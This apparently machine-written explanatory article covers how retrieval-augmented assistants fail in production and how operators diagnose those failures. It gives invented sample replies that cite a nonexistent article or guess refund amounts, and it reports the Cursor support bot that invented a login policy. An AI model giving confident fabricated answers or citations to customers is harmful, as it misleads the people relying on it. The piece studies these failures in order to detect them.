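# How language models fail in production retrieval-augmented generation: fabricated references, padding and answers given instead of escalation

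## What a retrieval-augmented assistant does

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds the documents in a fixed collection, the knowledge base, that best match a question. A program adds them to a language model's input alongside the question, and the model writes its answer from them. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the method under that name in 2020. Organisations mostly use it for material that the model's training didn't include, such as internal manuals, case records and support policies. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) credits it with reducing fabrication and letting readers check an answer against the documents behind it.

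Some fabrication still occurs, however. A deployed assistant may cite an article that does not exist, or a real one unrelated to the claim. It may write four paragraphs without answering the question, or answer when it should have passed the question to a person. Following one question through the whole system helps show where these failures arise.

### A refund question the policy does not cover

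In this invented example, an online shop sells a coffee machine for $200 and a grinder for $80, or the pair for $240. A customer who bought the pair eleven days ago asks the shop's assistant whether they can return the unopened grinder and keep the machine, and how much they would get back. The shop's returns article, KB-104, offers a refund within 30 days on unopened items bought individually. Another article, KB-131, describes the bundle discount. Nothing in the knowledge base covers returning one item from a bundle.

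At least three amounts are defensible. The customer could get $80 (the grinder's list price), $40 (what they paid minus the price of the machine alone), or about $69 (the grinder's proportional share of the bundle price). Perhaps the returns team settled this long ago and nobody wrote it down.

Gaps of this kind turn up in well-kept knowledge bases too. Bako, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills*, tested an assistant at Airbnb that drafts guidance for human support staff from 2,881 internal articles. On 22 of 132 real cases, the quotations it collected were not enough to reconstruct the procedure that specialists had approved. The researchers read through those 22 and typically found a step that experienced staff knew and no article contained. (This was their own informal reading, without counts per category.)

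### From article to answer

Before the customer writes, a program cuts the articles into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. In OpenAI's file search tool for developers, each passage is 800 tokens long by default (a token is a word or part of one) and shares 400 tokens with the next. Because of this overlap, a rule split by one cut may appear whole in the next passage. The overlap doesn't help when an exception is three pages below the rule it modifies. LinkedIn's support assistant, which Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, also tags each document with its product, language and date, and removes outdated content from the search.

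When a customer asks a question, OpenAI's tool rewrites it into better queries, splits it into several if it is complicated, and searches by both keyword and meaning. It then reranks the results and passes on at most 20 passages. For the grinder question, the likely results are KB-104, KB-131 and perhaps KB-212, an article on replacing faulty grinders. None of these answers the question, though all closely match its words and topic, because the search can only rank articles that exist.

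In the original form of RAG, the language model receives the search results but plays no part in the search. In agentic RAG, the model chooses what to search for and can search again if the first results look inadequate. LinkedIn's and Airbnb's assistants both work this way. This makes failures harder to diagnose, because the model may have caused a bad search.

Next, a program assembles the prompt. The prompt contains the shop's instructions (answer only from the passages, cite the article), then the passages, each under its identifier, then the question. The model generates a reply that includes identifiers, and ordinary software turns those into links. Some systems then check the reply. At Airbnb, a script compares every quotation with the article it cites and rejects any output whose quotations are not verbatim. All 1,769 quotations in the test run met that standard, allowing for differences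 such as curly and straight apostrophes. The check guarantees that the words appear in the article, but not that they bear on the customer's problem, as the 22 cases show.

The last component hands cases over to a person. *ShopEase* (2026), a prototype support system, has a separate escalation stage between retrieval and the reply, so it can hand over a case without first drafting an answer. The system also has to choose the right team. On a labelled set of 356 routing decisions, Wang and colleagues raised the share sent to the correct human queue from 38.2% to 68.8%.

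### Why the model can depart from the passages

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, write the generation step as

$$\hat{y} \sim p_\theta(Y \mid I, q, S_q)$$

The assistant samples its answer $\hat{y}$ from a probability distribution over possible texts. The distribution depends on the instructions $I$, the question $q$, the retrieved documents $S_q$ and the model's weights $\theta$. The weights hold the model's parametric knowledge, which is whatever it can state from training without any document. An instruction to use only the retrieved documents does not remove this knowledge. A model trained on the refund policies of thousands of shops can produce a typical rule about bundles as fluently as it can copy this shop's rule about single items.

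The model writes one token at a time, each conditioned on everything before it, and it generates citations the same way as prose. After "see article KB-1", it usually copies the remaining two digits from a passage, but nothing in the process checks whether KB-118, for example, exists. The tone of a reply also affects what follows. Once a reply has opened with "Yes, you can", the most natural continuation is an amount, whether or not the passages contain one.

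Models usually follow a single passage that clearly states the answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models did so in 94 to 100 percent of trials, provided nothing in the prompt called up a competing answer from training. The paper points to two mechanisms behind the exceptions. Some attention heads, the components that copy material forward from the input, fail to retain the passage, and feed-forward layers overwrite it with stored facts.

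The grinder question has no such passage, only passages that look as if they should help. Yeh and Li tested this situation by giving models one document at a time, which was either relevant, distracting (close to the question in meaning but no help in answering it) or random. On trivia questions that one of the models, Gemma3-27B, could not answer unaided, it declined to answer 98.1% of the time and was wrong 1.9% of the time when given a random document. When given a distracting document, it was wrong 25.1% of the time. KB-131 is a distracting document by this definition.

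Yeh and Li's analysis of the models' internal states suggests why. The states produced by random documents separate from the others partway through the network, while those for relevant and distracting documents stay mixed until late and never separate fully. Even with a relevant document, the same model got 27.8% of these hard questions wrong. Yeh and Li connect this to the later layers, where the internal state drifts back towards what it would have been with no document. They observed the drift but did not intervene on it, so this causal explanation remains an interpretation. The questions were also trivia, which differ from questions about a refund policy.

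Support work is also harder than trivia because a single request can depend on many documents. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built a simulated bank with 698 support documents and tasks that need 18.6 of them on average. When they skipped the search and put the necessary documents in the prompt, the best model they tested, Claude-4.5-Opus, completed 39.7% of the tasks. Stronger models have appeared since. The tasks also require the assistant to change account records correctly, so not every failure is a failure to use the documents.

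### Sufficient context, abstention and escalation

Whether the assistant should answer depends on what the search retrieved. The standard term comes from *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). A question has sufficient context if the retrieved text contains enough information to construct a plausible answer. Text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient. The paper gives the example of asking which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, it is sufficient. The articles retrieved for the grinder question are insufficient because they are consistent with several answers and give no basis for choosing one.

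An operator can apply this definition to live traffic because it does not require knowing the correct answer. It also does not require the text to be true. If KB-104 were two years out of date, it would still be sufficient context for a wrong answer about single items, and the fault would lie with whoever maintains the knowledge base.

Joren and colleagues say a model should answer when the context and its parametric knowledge are together enough, and should otherwise abstain or ask for more information. That seems right for general facts. But when the question is about a shop's private refund rule, the model should use its parametric knowledge only for ordinary language and arithmetic.

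Abstention means declining to answer a question and saying that the available information does not settle it. Escalation means passing the question or the decision to a person. The two often go together, but an assistant can abstain without referring the customer to anyone, and it can rightly escalate a case with a clear rule when that rule requires a manager. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of chat assistants with simulated customers, requires the assistant to escalate in 34 of its 132 support cases and to approve or refuse by rule in 71. How readily a deployed assistant should abstain or escalate depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

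A good reply to the grinder question is short. "Our returns policy covers items bought singly, and I can't find a rule for returning one item from a bundle. I've sent your question to the returns team, who will email you." (The second sentence has to be true, of course.) Here are four bad ones:

- "Yes. Under KB-118, Partial Bundle Returns, we refund the grinder at its share of the bundle price, $68.57." There is no KB-118. This is a fabricated reference.
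- "Yes, you can return the grinder for a full refund of $80 (KB-212)." KB-212 exists, but it covers replacing faulty grinders. This is an unsupported citation: a real document that does not back the claim attached to it.
- A reply of 250 words that thanks the customer, explains the 30-day window, describes the bundle discount, gives advice on packaging and offers further help, without ever stating whether the grinder can go back. Nearly all of it is padding, text that could go without the customer losing anything they need.
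- "You'll receive $40 once the grinder reaches our warehouse." This is a confident guess, with no source for anyone to check.

These failures differ a good deal in how easy they are to catch. A script with a list of valid identifiers will catch KB-118 but not KB-212, because somebody has to read that article to see the problem. The padded reply may contain no false sentences, in which case a check for factual errors will pass it. If the returns team does refund $40, a reviewer who compares the reply with the outcome will mark the guess correct, although the assistant had no basis for it.

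All four are model-layer failures. The term covers bad answers the model gives despite having sufficient retrieved text, and answers it gives when it should have detected that the text was insufficient. The invented case is easy to classify because we know what the knowledge base contains and what the search returned, but we rarely know either for public incidents.

### Two public cases

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known chatbot dispute, probably did not involve a language model. Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website in November 2022, after a grandmother's death. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply linked to an Air Canada page that excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the discount, which the airline refused.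 Air Canada argued that the correct rule was on its website and that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small claims body in British Columbia, rejected both arguments, found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* reports that a spokesperson later said the airline had developed it before generative AI was available. The law firm McMillan, in *A Word of Caution*, suggests that the bot may have matched keywords to prewritten answers, one of them inaccurate or out of date. Retellings often omit this. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) presents the case as a model filling a gap in its knowledge, which the airline's statement contradicts. The decision matters as an early ruling on who is responsible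 for a chatbot's mistakes. It is very weak evidence about RAG, even though a reply that links to a page contradicting it looks just like an unsupported citation.

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool made by Anysphere, were logged out when they switched between devices. Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that those who wrote to support got an email from "Sam" calling the logouts expected behaviour under a new login policy. eWeek, relying on a since-deleted Reddit post, quotes the email as limiting customers to "one device per subscription". Sam was an AI bot and the policy did not exist. Cofounder Michael Truell acknowledged the error on Reddit and wrote that the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts. By then some users had reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

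That may well have been a confident guess from a language model. But the public accounts do not establish whether Sam searched any documents, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* lists the developer of the underlying model as unknown. If there was a search, it may have found nothing about logouts, in which case the model should have abstained. It may instead have returned an old draft or a page about another product's device limit, in which case the search or the knowledge base was partly at fault. Or the bot may have had no retrieval and written from its instructions and parametric knowledge. The email is consistent with each of these explanations, and telling them apart requires the passages the model received.

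Even the company running an assistant may not have kept the search results. OpenAI's *File search* documentation says that answers come with references to files, but that the response includes the search results only if the developer requests them.

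## Telling model failures from retrieval failures

An operator who keeps the retrieved passages with each reply can often work out where a bad answer came from. Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) describe in *AskALCF* how they do this for the assistant at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, a US supercomputing centre whose users ask about tasks such as logging in and submitting jobs.

Their method applies Joren and colleagues' sufficient-context test twice. The first result, R, is whether the passages the model received were sufficient to answer the question. The second, C, is whether the whole knowledge base was sufficient, including documents the search did not return.

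### The R and C tests

For each reply, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Look for broken tools. If the search service was down or a tool returned an error, the case goes to the platform team and nobody scores the answer.
2. Look for breaches of fixed answering rules. A reply about the wrong supercomputer, or one that should have asked the user for a missing detail, goes to whoever maintains the prompt.
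3. Decide R from the question and the retrieved passages.
4. If R is false, decide C by searching the knowledge base much more widely. If C is true, this is a retrieval failure, because a good enough document existed and the search missed it. If C is false too, it is a documentation gap, and someone has to write the missing page.
5. If R is true, examine the answer. The model is at fault if it cited a file path or software module that appears nowhere in the knowledge base, contradicted the passages, or followed them and still reached a wrong conclusion.
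6. Label the reply healthy only if there is positive evidence that the passages were sufficient and the answer was faithful and correct. If no label fits the evidence, mark the reply unknown and pass it to a person.

Jiang and colleagues wrote these checks as an ordered list of 28 rules, which they call a rule tree. The first matching rule determines the label.

The grinder question fails both tests, so the problem is a documentation gap. It would be a retrieval failure if the shop had an article on bundle returns but the search ranked it 21st, one place too low to reach the model.

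C is harder to decide than R, because no judge can read a whole knowledge base for every question. At Argonne, a language model rewrites the question in several ways, and the system searches by both meaning and keyword. For complicated questions, the system also lists the separate things an answer needs, marks the essential ones and searches for each. The marking step has no access to the search results, so it can't label a fact unimportant because the search failed to find it. C can still be wrongly judged false if the wider search misses something. In an early pilot on 97 replies, the software wrongly reported a documentation gap ten times, and four times after repairs.

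R is scored before the answer's quality because a model that receives the wrong passages will usually give a wrong or incomplete answer. Scoring the answer first would count most of the search's misses as model failures. Retrieval can also cause apparent fabrications. Cutting a document into passages can damage a real file path, which the model then copies. Jiang and colleagues count this as a retrieval failure, not a fabricated reference.

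The person judging R must not see the model's answer. A judge who has just read a bad answer is inclined to think the passages were poor, and one who has read a fluent answer may assume the passages supported it. R would then partly measure the answer and could no longer separate retrieval failures from model failures.

Results from Dell suggest that, in practice, the answer can influence an LLM judge's score for the retrieved passages. In *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems*, Chhabra, Medrano and Verma (2026) compared two models behind the same retrieval pipeline. GPT-4 scored each support reply on eight measures in a single call, with both the passages and the answer in view. On the longer queries, the average score for context sufficiency was 0.74 with one model and 0.65 with the other. Two models that receive the same passages should get nearly the same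 sufficiency score, so the answers probably influenced the judge, although differences in the passages may explain some of the gap. Two experts checked the judge's scores on 60 replies, but only on three other measures.

### What the procedure found at Argonne

Jiang and colleagues ran the procedure on 2,174 replies from live use. At first it could not attribute 900 of them (41.4%). After revisions this fell to 309 (14.2%), mainly because the earlier version had returned no verdict on R for 729 replies. The revised procedure covers more replies, but that doesn't show that its labels are right.

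To check the software's labels, three scientists labelled 150 of the replies themselves, and a fourth settled disagreements. The software agreed with them on 108 replies before the revisions and 123 (82%) after. On the 52 replies that the researchers held back while designing the revisions, agreement rose from 35 to 40. About two thirds of the 150 replies had only one labeller. The researchers chose the sample to cover the different kinds of failure, so 82% is not an estimate of accuracy on ordinary traffic. They warn that their figures for rare labels, including model failure, are unreliable.

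An agent judge, a language model that can search the knowledge base, then audited the labels. The rule tree had classed 159 of 2,169 replies (7.3%) as model failures, while the agent judge classed 85 (3.9%) that way. Neither figure is the final count, because the judge can overrule the tree only where one of seven kinds of rule produced the label.

The two sets of replies also overlap less than the totals suggest. Of the 159 replies the tree attributed to the model, the judge classified 59 as healthy and attributed another 31 to the prompt. So at most 69 replies (3.2%) were attributed to the model by both, and at least 175 (8.1%) by one or both. On the 98 expert-labelled replies used for design, the judge alone was right ten times and the tree alone seven times, which gives little reason to prefer either count.

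A model-failure rate from a procedure like this could easily double or halve with a different judge, even on the same logs and with the same definitions. If an operator swaps in a new model and the rate drops from 7% to 5%, the drop means little unless the same judge produced both figures, and even then reruns add noise. When Jiang and colleagues ran the C search twice with identical settings, the question rewrites differed for all 78 questions they tested, which changed the final label for 16% of replies. They now store the rewrites and reuse them. A harmless rewording of a prompt changed 9 of 171 labels in one run and 11 in another. Anyone claiming a rate should also report the results of a rerun with nothing changed, and how often people agreed with the "model" label in particular.

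An operator can also test a diagnosis by changing one thing and replaying the question. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, recommends varying the model, the instructions and the tools separately, and keeping a "multi-cause" or "unknown" label when replay cannot isolate the cause. Otherwise the operator may train the model to work around a broken tool.

The Argonne team tested a prompt repair and a documentation repair this way. For the documentation repair, they added a newly written page to the prompt for questions about AI coding assistants that their procedure had labelled as a gap. The answers then used 20% of the expected facts, up from 7%. With an unrelated page of the same length, they used 6%. This supports the diagnosis, though only four of the test questions depended on the new page.

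Replay is especially useful in agentic RAG, where the model's own query may have caused what the tests label a retrieval failure. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) studies this by planting faults at known steps of multi-step searches. A late step with thin evidence may be the cause of a wrong answer, a consequence of an earlier fault, or harmless. To tell these apart, the operator needs a log of every query and its results, as well as the final passages.

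### Replies that should have been abstentions

The Argonne scheme gives each reply exactly one label, which hides some model failures. For example, one reply to the grinder question cites KB-118, an article that doesn't exist. R and C are both false, so the scheme sends the case to the documentation team without checking the citation. The team can write the missing rule about bundles, and the next customer who asks will probably get a correct answer. But the model also invented an article when it should have abstained, and it may do so again on another undocumented subject. The scheme also hides the model's failure when the search misses a document and the model answers anyway. The counts of 159 and 85 leave out such answers.

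Assistants differ widely in how they respond to the same documentation gap. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial products loaded with the same 1,000 documents, asking each product 18 questions that the documents could not answer, three times per question. Every one of these cases is a documentation gap under the R and C tests, but CustomGPT.ai's product answered 16.7% of the time, OpenAI's 22.2% and Google's 98.1%. The paper's authors work for CustomGPT.ai, and 18 questions are too few to separate the two lowest rates.

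It isn't clear how much of that difference comes from the models. In 89% of the cases where CustomGPT.ai's product declined one of the other questions, its search had returned no sources. The product may stop automatically when the search returns nothing, without relying on the model to detect this.

A second label would fix the scheme. Whenever R is false, the operator could record whether the model abstained, and count any answer as a model-layer failure in addition to the retrieval failure or documentation gap. This should need little extra work, because Argonne's software already distinguishes full, partial and no abstention. A person would need to read the partial abstentions, because they can still contain a guess, as in "I can't find a rule for bundles, but you'll probably get $40."

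Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, treat unanswerable questions the opposite way. They sort errors into 16 types across four stages: cutting documents into passages, retrieval, reranking and generation. If their automatic classifier finds no passage in the source documents that contains the answer, it labels the error a generation error.

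One taxonomy separates abstention failures from fabricated content. In an abstention failure, the model gives a wrong answer when it should have abstained. In one example, the model had passages about a company's activities in 2018 but nothing on fundraising, and replied that the company had raised no money that December. Fabricated content is unsupported material in a reply to a question that the documents do answer. In the example of this, the model invented a history of Parkinson's disease for a patient whose records describe him as generally healthy before his symptoms began.

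These types differ in whether the question had an answer, but the model may do much the same thing in both. The invented KB-118 would count as an abstention failure under this taxonomy, so someone who looked for fabricated references only under "fabricated content" would miss it.

Only 6 of the 832 errors on English questions from fields such as finance, law and medicine were classified as abstention failures, which is probably an undercount. Leung and colleagues illustrate three other error types (overlong passages, irrelevant passages ranked too high, and overreliance on parametric knowledge) with cases where the model gave an answer when the correct response was "unable to answer".

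### Is retrieval mainly at fault?

Many practitioners attribute most RAG failures to retrieval. Redgate, a database software company, writes that in a RAG system "hallucination usually comes from the retrieval layer". A tutorial by the cloud provider DigitalOcean states that "most failures happen before the LLM sees a query", and that developers often wrongly blame the model. This reasoning is sensible, because a model can't use a document it never received. A search that matches on similarity can return the manual for version 3.1 when the user asked about 3.2, or a refund rule without its exception. However, neither company gives counts of failures.

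Redgate also argues that when the search finds nothing useful and the model answers anyway, the result is "not a model failure; it is an architecture failure," because the designers should have added a threshold that blocks the answer. That is a reasonable way to assign engineering work, and the behaviour of CustomGPT.ai's product suggests that such a block may help. But counting unwarranted answers as architecture failures settles part of the dispute by definition, because it leaves far fewer failures to attribute to the model.

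The Argonne logs offer limited support for the practitioners' view. The final labels attribute 1,295 replies to some kind of failure. The rule tree's 159 model failures would be about 12% of that total, and the agent judge's 85 about 7%. The remaining failures include some attributed to prompts, tools and missing documentation, as well as to retrieval. In a separate check on questions from users, 76% of the facts missing from the retrieved passages were in the knowledge base.

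The best experimental support for the view that retrieval is the bottleneck comes from questions that need several documents. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) searched 609 news articles for the two to four facts that each question required. The top ten passages included at least one of the facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%. Given ten passages, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered 60%, 48% and 44% of 50 test questions correctly. When the models instead received every article that held a needed fact, along with 20 irrelevant articles, their scores rose to 86%, 82% and 78%.

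On those figures, between 60 and 65% of each model's errors disappeared when the right articles were guaranteed to be present. This split is rough because the sample is small and the conditions differed in more than the search. The models still got 14 to 22% of the questions wrong with all the sources provided. Banerjee and colleagues also excluded this dataset's unanswerable questions, so the test could not show whether a model answered when it should have abstained.

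Small models appear to be responsible for a much larger share of failures. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested models of up to 7 billion parameters on questions they could not answer alone, giving them a passage chosen because it contained the words of the answer. They still failed on 85 to 100% of the questions. This probably overstates the models' share of the fault. Answers were scored by exact match, and looser scoring would raise the largest model from about 15% correct to about 21%. A passage can also contain the words of the answer without giving enough information to answer the question. Even so, a better search engine would have done little for these models.

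The split between retrieval and generation errors also depends on the questions. Leung and colleagues, whose pipeline used the small model Llama-3-8B, attributed 33% of errors to generation on the finance, law and medicine questions. Generation accounted for 76% of errors on questions about Wikipedia, for which the dataset's makers had prepared self-contained paragraphs. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) attributes 47% of errors to retrieval on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that often depend on obscure facts.

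How many errors count as model failures depends on the method used to sort them. Leung and colleagues checked 377 errors by hand and attributed 93 of them to generation, while their automatic classifier attributed 122. The human annotators and the classifier agreed on the stage in 57.8% of cases. The annotators looked for the earliest stage that went wrong, whereas the classifier starts from generation and works backwards, which may be why it attributed more errors to that stage.

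*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong, gives "production frequencies" of 40.9% for retrieval failures, 28.2% for augmentation failures (in how the system combines passages into a prompt) and 30.9% for generation failures. These figures come from a synthesis of more than 150 papers, not from counting failures in any assistant's logs.

The categories don't match the R and C tests either. Guo's retrieval figure includes 12.7% for cases where the knowledge base lacks the answer, which Argonne would call documentation gaps. Excluding these cases lowers the retrieval figure to 28.2%, below the generation figure. Some of the augmentation figure arguably counts as model failure, such as the 5.2% for instructions that lose influence as the prompt grows. The same numbers can therefore support blaming either retrieval or the model, and they are unsuitable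 as rates for deployed systems.

Retrieval may well cause most failures in assistants that use a capable model to answer questions spanning several documents. However, none of these sources establishes this using production logs while also counting the answers a model should not have given.

An accurate percentage breakdown of errors can still mislead someone deciding what to fix. After Leung and colleagues changed how they split documents and passed more passages to the model, total errors on the finance, law and medicine questions fell from 832 to 534. Generation errors rose only from 272 to 288, but their share of the total rose from 32.7% to 53.9%, mostly because there were fewer errors of other kinds.

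Passing on more passages can also make it harder for the model to answer well. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), retrieving more text made the right passage more likely to be present, but answer quality peaked at a moderate amount and then declined. An operator who tracks failures per thousand questions, separately for each cause, can see whether a change to the search has reduced failures overall or replaced some retrieval failures with model failures.

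## References to documents that do not exist

Fabricated references are probably the easiest model failure to count, but a missing document doesn't prove that the model made up the reference. The software may have broken the link, or the shop may have deleted the page. The customer gets a useless link in all three cases, but each problem has a different fix.

### Four kinds of bad reference

Suppose the reply to the grinder question cites an article that does not help the customer. At least four things could have happened:

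- The model invented the reference. Nobody at the shop ever wrote a KB-118.
- The reference was real, and something damaged it on the way to the customer. The link to KB-104 might have lost its last character.
- The page used to exist. KB-104 still points readers to KB-089, which the shop retired last spring, and the model copied the link faithfully.
- The document exists, but the model never received it. KB-140, on delivery to islands, is a genuine article that the search did not return for this question.

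Only KB-118 is a fabricated reference. KB-140 may be the hardest for the customer to recognise as a mistake, because the link opens.

The same product can both break real links and invent new ones. Drupal's *Assistant rewrites links poorly or hallucinates links sometimes*, a bug report about an assistant for building websites, describes links that broke because the assistant had added a hash or a placeholder host such as example.com, as well as links that it made up. In *In AI Agent Studio, agent is randomly adding nested HTML Anchor tags*, a user of an Oracle product complains that an agent sometimes broke a working link by wrapping it in a second layer of HTML. An operator who counted all of these as fabrications would blame the model's knowledge for what is partly a formatting problem.

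A false reference can also include a real identifier that belongs to a different document. *CiteAnchor* (2026), which describes a tool for detecting false citations, gives the example of a supposed survey on deploying language models efficiently. The preprint number in the reference leads to a paper comparing traditional search with search based on language models, so a program that only tested whether the number worked would have accepted it. Searching the web for the title would not have shown whether the survey existed either, because other pages had repeated the false reference.

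### Where invented identifiers come from

Identifiers are mostly arbitrary. Nothing in a returns policy implies that its number is 104, so a model that doesn't copy or recall the number can only guess one in the right format.

*Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) studies this failure using the names of skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. One skill for troubleshooting a product called Retell AI has "common-errors" in its published name. GLM-4.5 instead recommended retellai-troubleshooting, retellai-troubleshooter, fix-retell-ai and retellai-debug, which are all plausible but wrong. The researchers got these variants by changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, but lowering it hardly reduced the errors. Larger models sometimes did better, but the largest they tested, with 30 billion parameters, still invented 11% of the 3,588 names it gave.

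Academic references have more parts to get wrong. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes correctly formatted DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications) that led to no publication, and author lists that combined plausible surnames from the right field. Such references pass a format check because each part looks right on its own. In *GhostCite* (2026), 50.29% of the 331,809 academic references that models supplied were invalid.

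Retrieval should help because it puts the correct identifier in the input for the model to copy, but the model can still introduce errors when it writes out the reference itself. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database may invent or corrupt the details while processing the search results.

### Invented links from models with web search

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) measures how often this happens on the open web. It starts with ten systems' existing answers to DRBench, a set of 100 research tasks in Chinese and English. Eight of the systems are search-augmented models, which answer after a single search step. The other two are deep research agents, which search and read over many steps and then write a long report.

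A program requested every link in the answers. If a page failed to load, the program looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. A failed link counted as stale if it had a saved copy there and as hallucinated if it did not. A page did not count as failed if the server refused access with code 403, which usually means that the site is blocking automated visitors.

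| System | Links | Failed to load | No saved copy ("hallucinated") | Saved copy ("stale") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
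| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The paper's abstract reports 53,090 DRBench links, but these ten rows add up to 23,269. The larger number may cover all 23 systems in the benchmark, since an appendix uses it as a total for "all models". The percentages come from each system's own count, so the discrepancy does not change them. All ten systems have since been superseded, so the rates may not describe current products.

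Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for search-augmented models. This comparison mostly reflects Gemini's agent, which supplied 73% of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than the search-augmented average. Two agents whose rates differ almost fourfold are too few to show that agents in general hallucinate more links.

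Gemini's agent averaged 113 links per report, so about 15 links in each report would have had no trace of ever existing. OpenAI's agent averaged 41 links, including one or two of this kind. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may be restricted to citing pages it has visited, while Gemini's may combine patterns from several addresses into a new one. They could not inspect either system to confirm this.

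They also infer that the four GPT models in the table fabricated every link that failed, because the archive had no saved copy of any of them. That may be right, but the archive would probably also have no copy of a real address if software had added stray characters to it. The four models also contributed only 1,421 links in total.

### Is 3 to 13% a lower bound?

Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as conservative lower bounds. I̶t is hard to see why.

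The paper's method counts a real page as hallucinated if it has gone offline and the Wayback Machine never saved it. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that this overcounts hallucinated links, yet lists it among the reasons for calling the rates lower bounds. Elsewhere, it says that gaps in the archive can make hallucinated links look stale. The reverse is true, because a missing copy can only make a stale link look hallucinated.

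The Internet Archive has gaps. Lozo (2026), citing Wired, reports that 241 sites block its crawler, including those of USA Today and the New York Times. The Archive says that such blocking leaves holes in the public record of the web.

The study also counted failed connections as dead links. When the researchers later opened a sample of problem links in a real browser, 52.3% of the 65 that had failed to connect belonged to working sites. The method also misses invented addresses that happen to open a page, because it counts them as live. It can therefore overcount or undercount, so 3 to 13% is better read as a rough estimate.

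That range comes only from DRBench. Rao and colleagues also collected 168,021 links from three newer models answering ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions written by specialists in 32 fields. They report that 8.2% of these links failed to load, with the rate ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, but they don't separate stale links from hallucinated ones.

The models may not have written those links either. For ExpertQA, the researchers took addresses from the data that each provider's search tool returned. For GPT-5.1, they used a field called "sources", which, according to OpenAI's documentation, lists every address the model consulted and is often longer than the list of citations. So GPT-5.1's average of 46 links per question is not a count of its citations. The failure rates probably reflect dead pages in search results more than invented links.

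### Giving the model a link checker

Rao and colleagues also released urlhealth, a tool that a model can use to test its own links. According to its PyPI page, the tool labels a link live if the page loads normally. If the server returns "not found" (code 404), the tool searches the Wayback Machine and labels the link dead if there is a saved copy, or likely hallucinated if there is none. It labels the link unknown for any other result, including a failed connection.

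In a test on 435 ExpertQA questions, three models could check their links and replace bad ones before finishing. The share of links that were dead or likely hallucinated fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These are large improvements, but the "below 1%" figure is uncertain. The paper's table of outcomes lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as likely hallucinated and another 0.6% as dead, a total of 2.4%. The tool also labelled 10 to 20% of links unknown. In the browser check of 600 unknown links from the earlier answers, 11% were dead. If the same proportion of unknown links were dead here, each model's rate of dead links would be one or two percentage points higher than the headline figure.

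A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. Forty-eight hallucinated links survived up to 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5% of the links in the model's final answers were not live. An operator can avoid this by having ordinary software remove the flagged links instead of relying on the model to do it.

Link checking takes extra time. Claude averaged four rounds of correction per question. A model can also pass the check by substituting any page that loads, even one unrelated to the claim.

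### Checking references in a private knowledge base

A private knowledge base allows a stricter test, because the operator knows which passages the model received. For the grinder question, the passages came from KB-104, KB-131 and KB-212. When the model finishes a draft, a program extracts every identifier and compares it with that list. If an identifier isn't on the list, the program looks it up in the full knowledge base, including retired articles.

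| Identifier in the draft | Supplied to the model? | In the knowledge base? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| KB-104 | Yes | Yes | Keep it |
| kb 104 | Yes, after standardising the format | Yes | Repair the format and keep it |
| KB-118 | No | No, and it never was | Reject the draft |
| KB-089 | No | Retired | Withhold the link and tell whoever maintains KB-104 |
| KB-140 | No | Yes | Withhold it, or fetch the article and have the model answer again |

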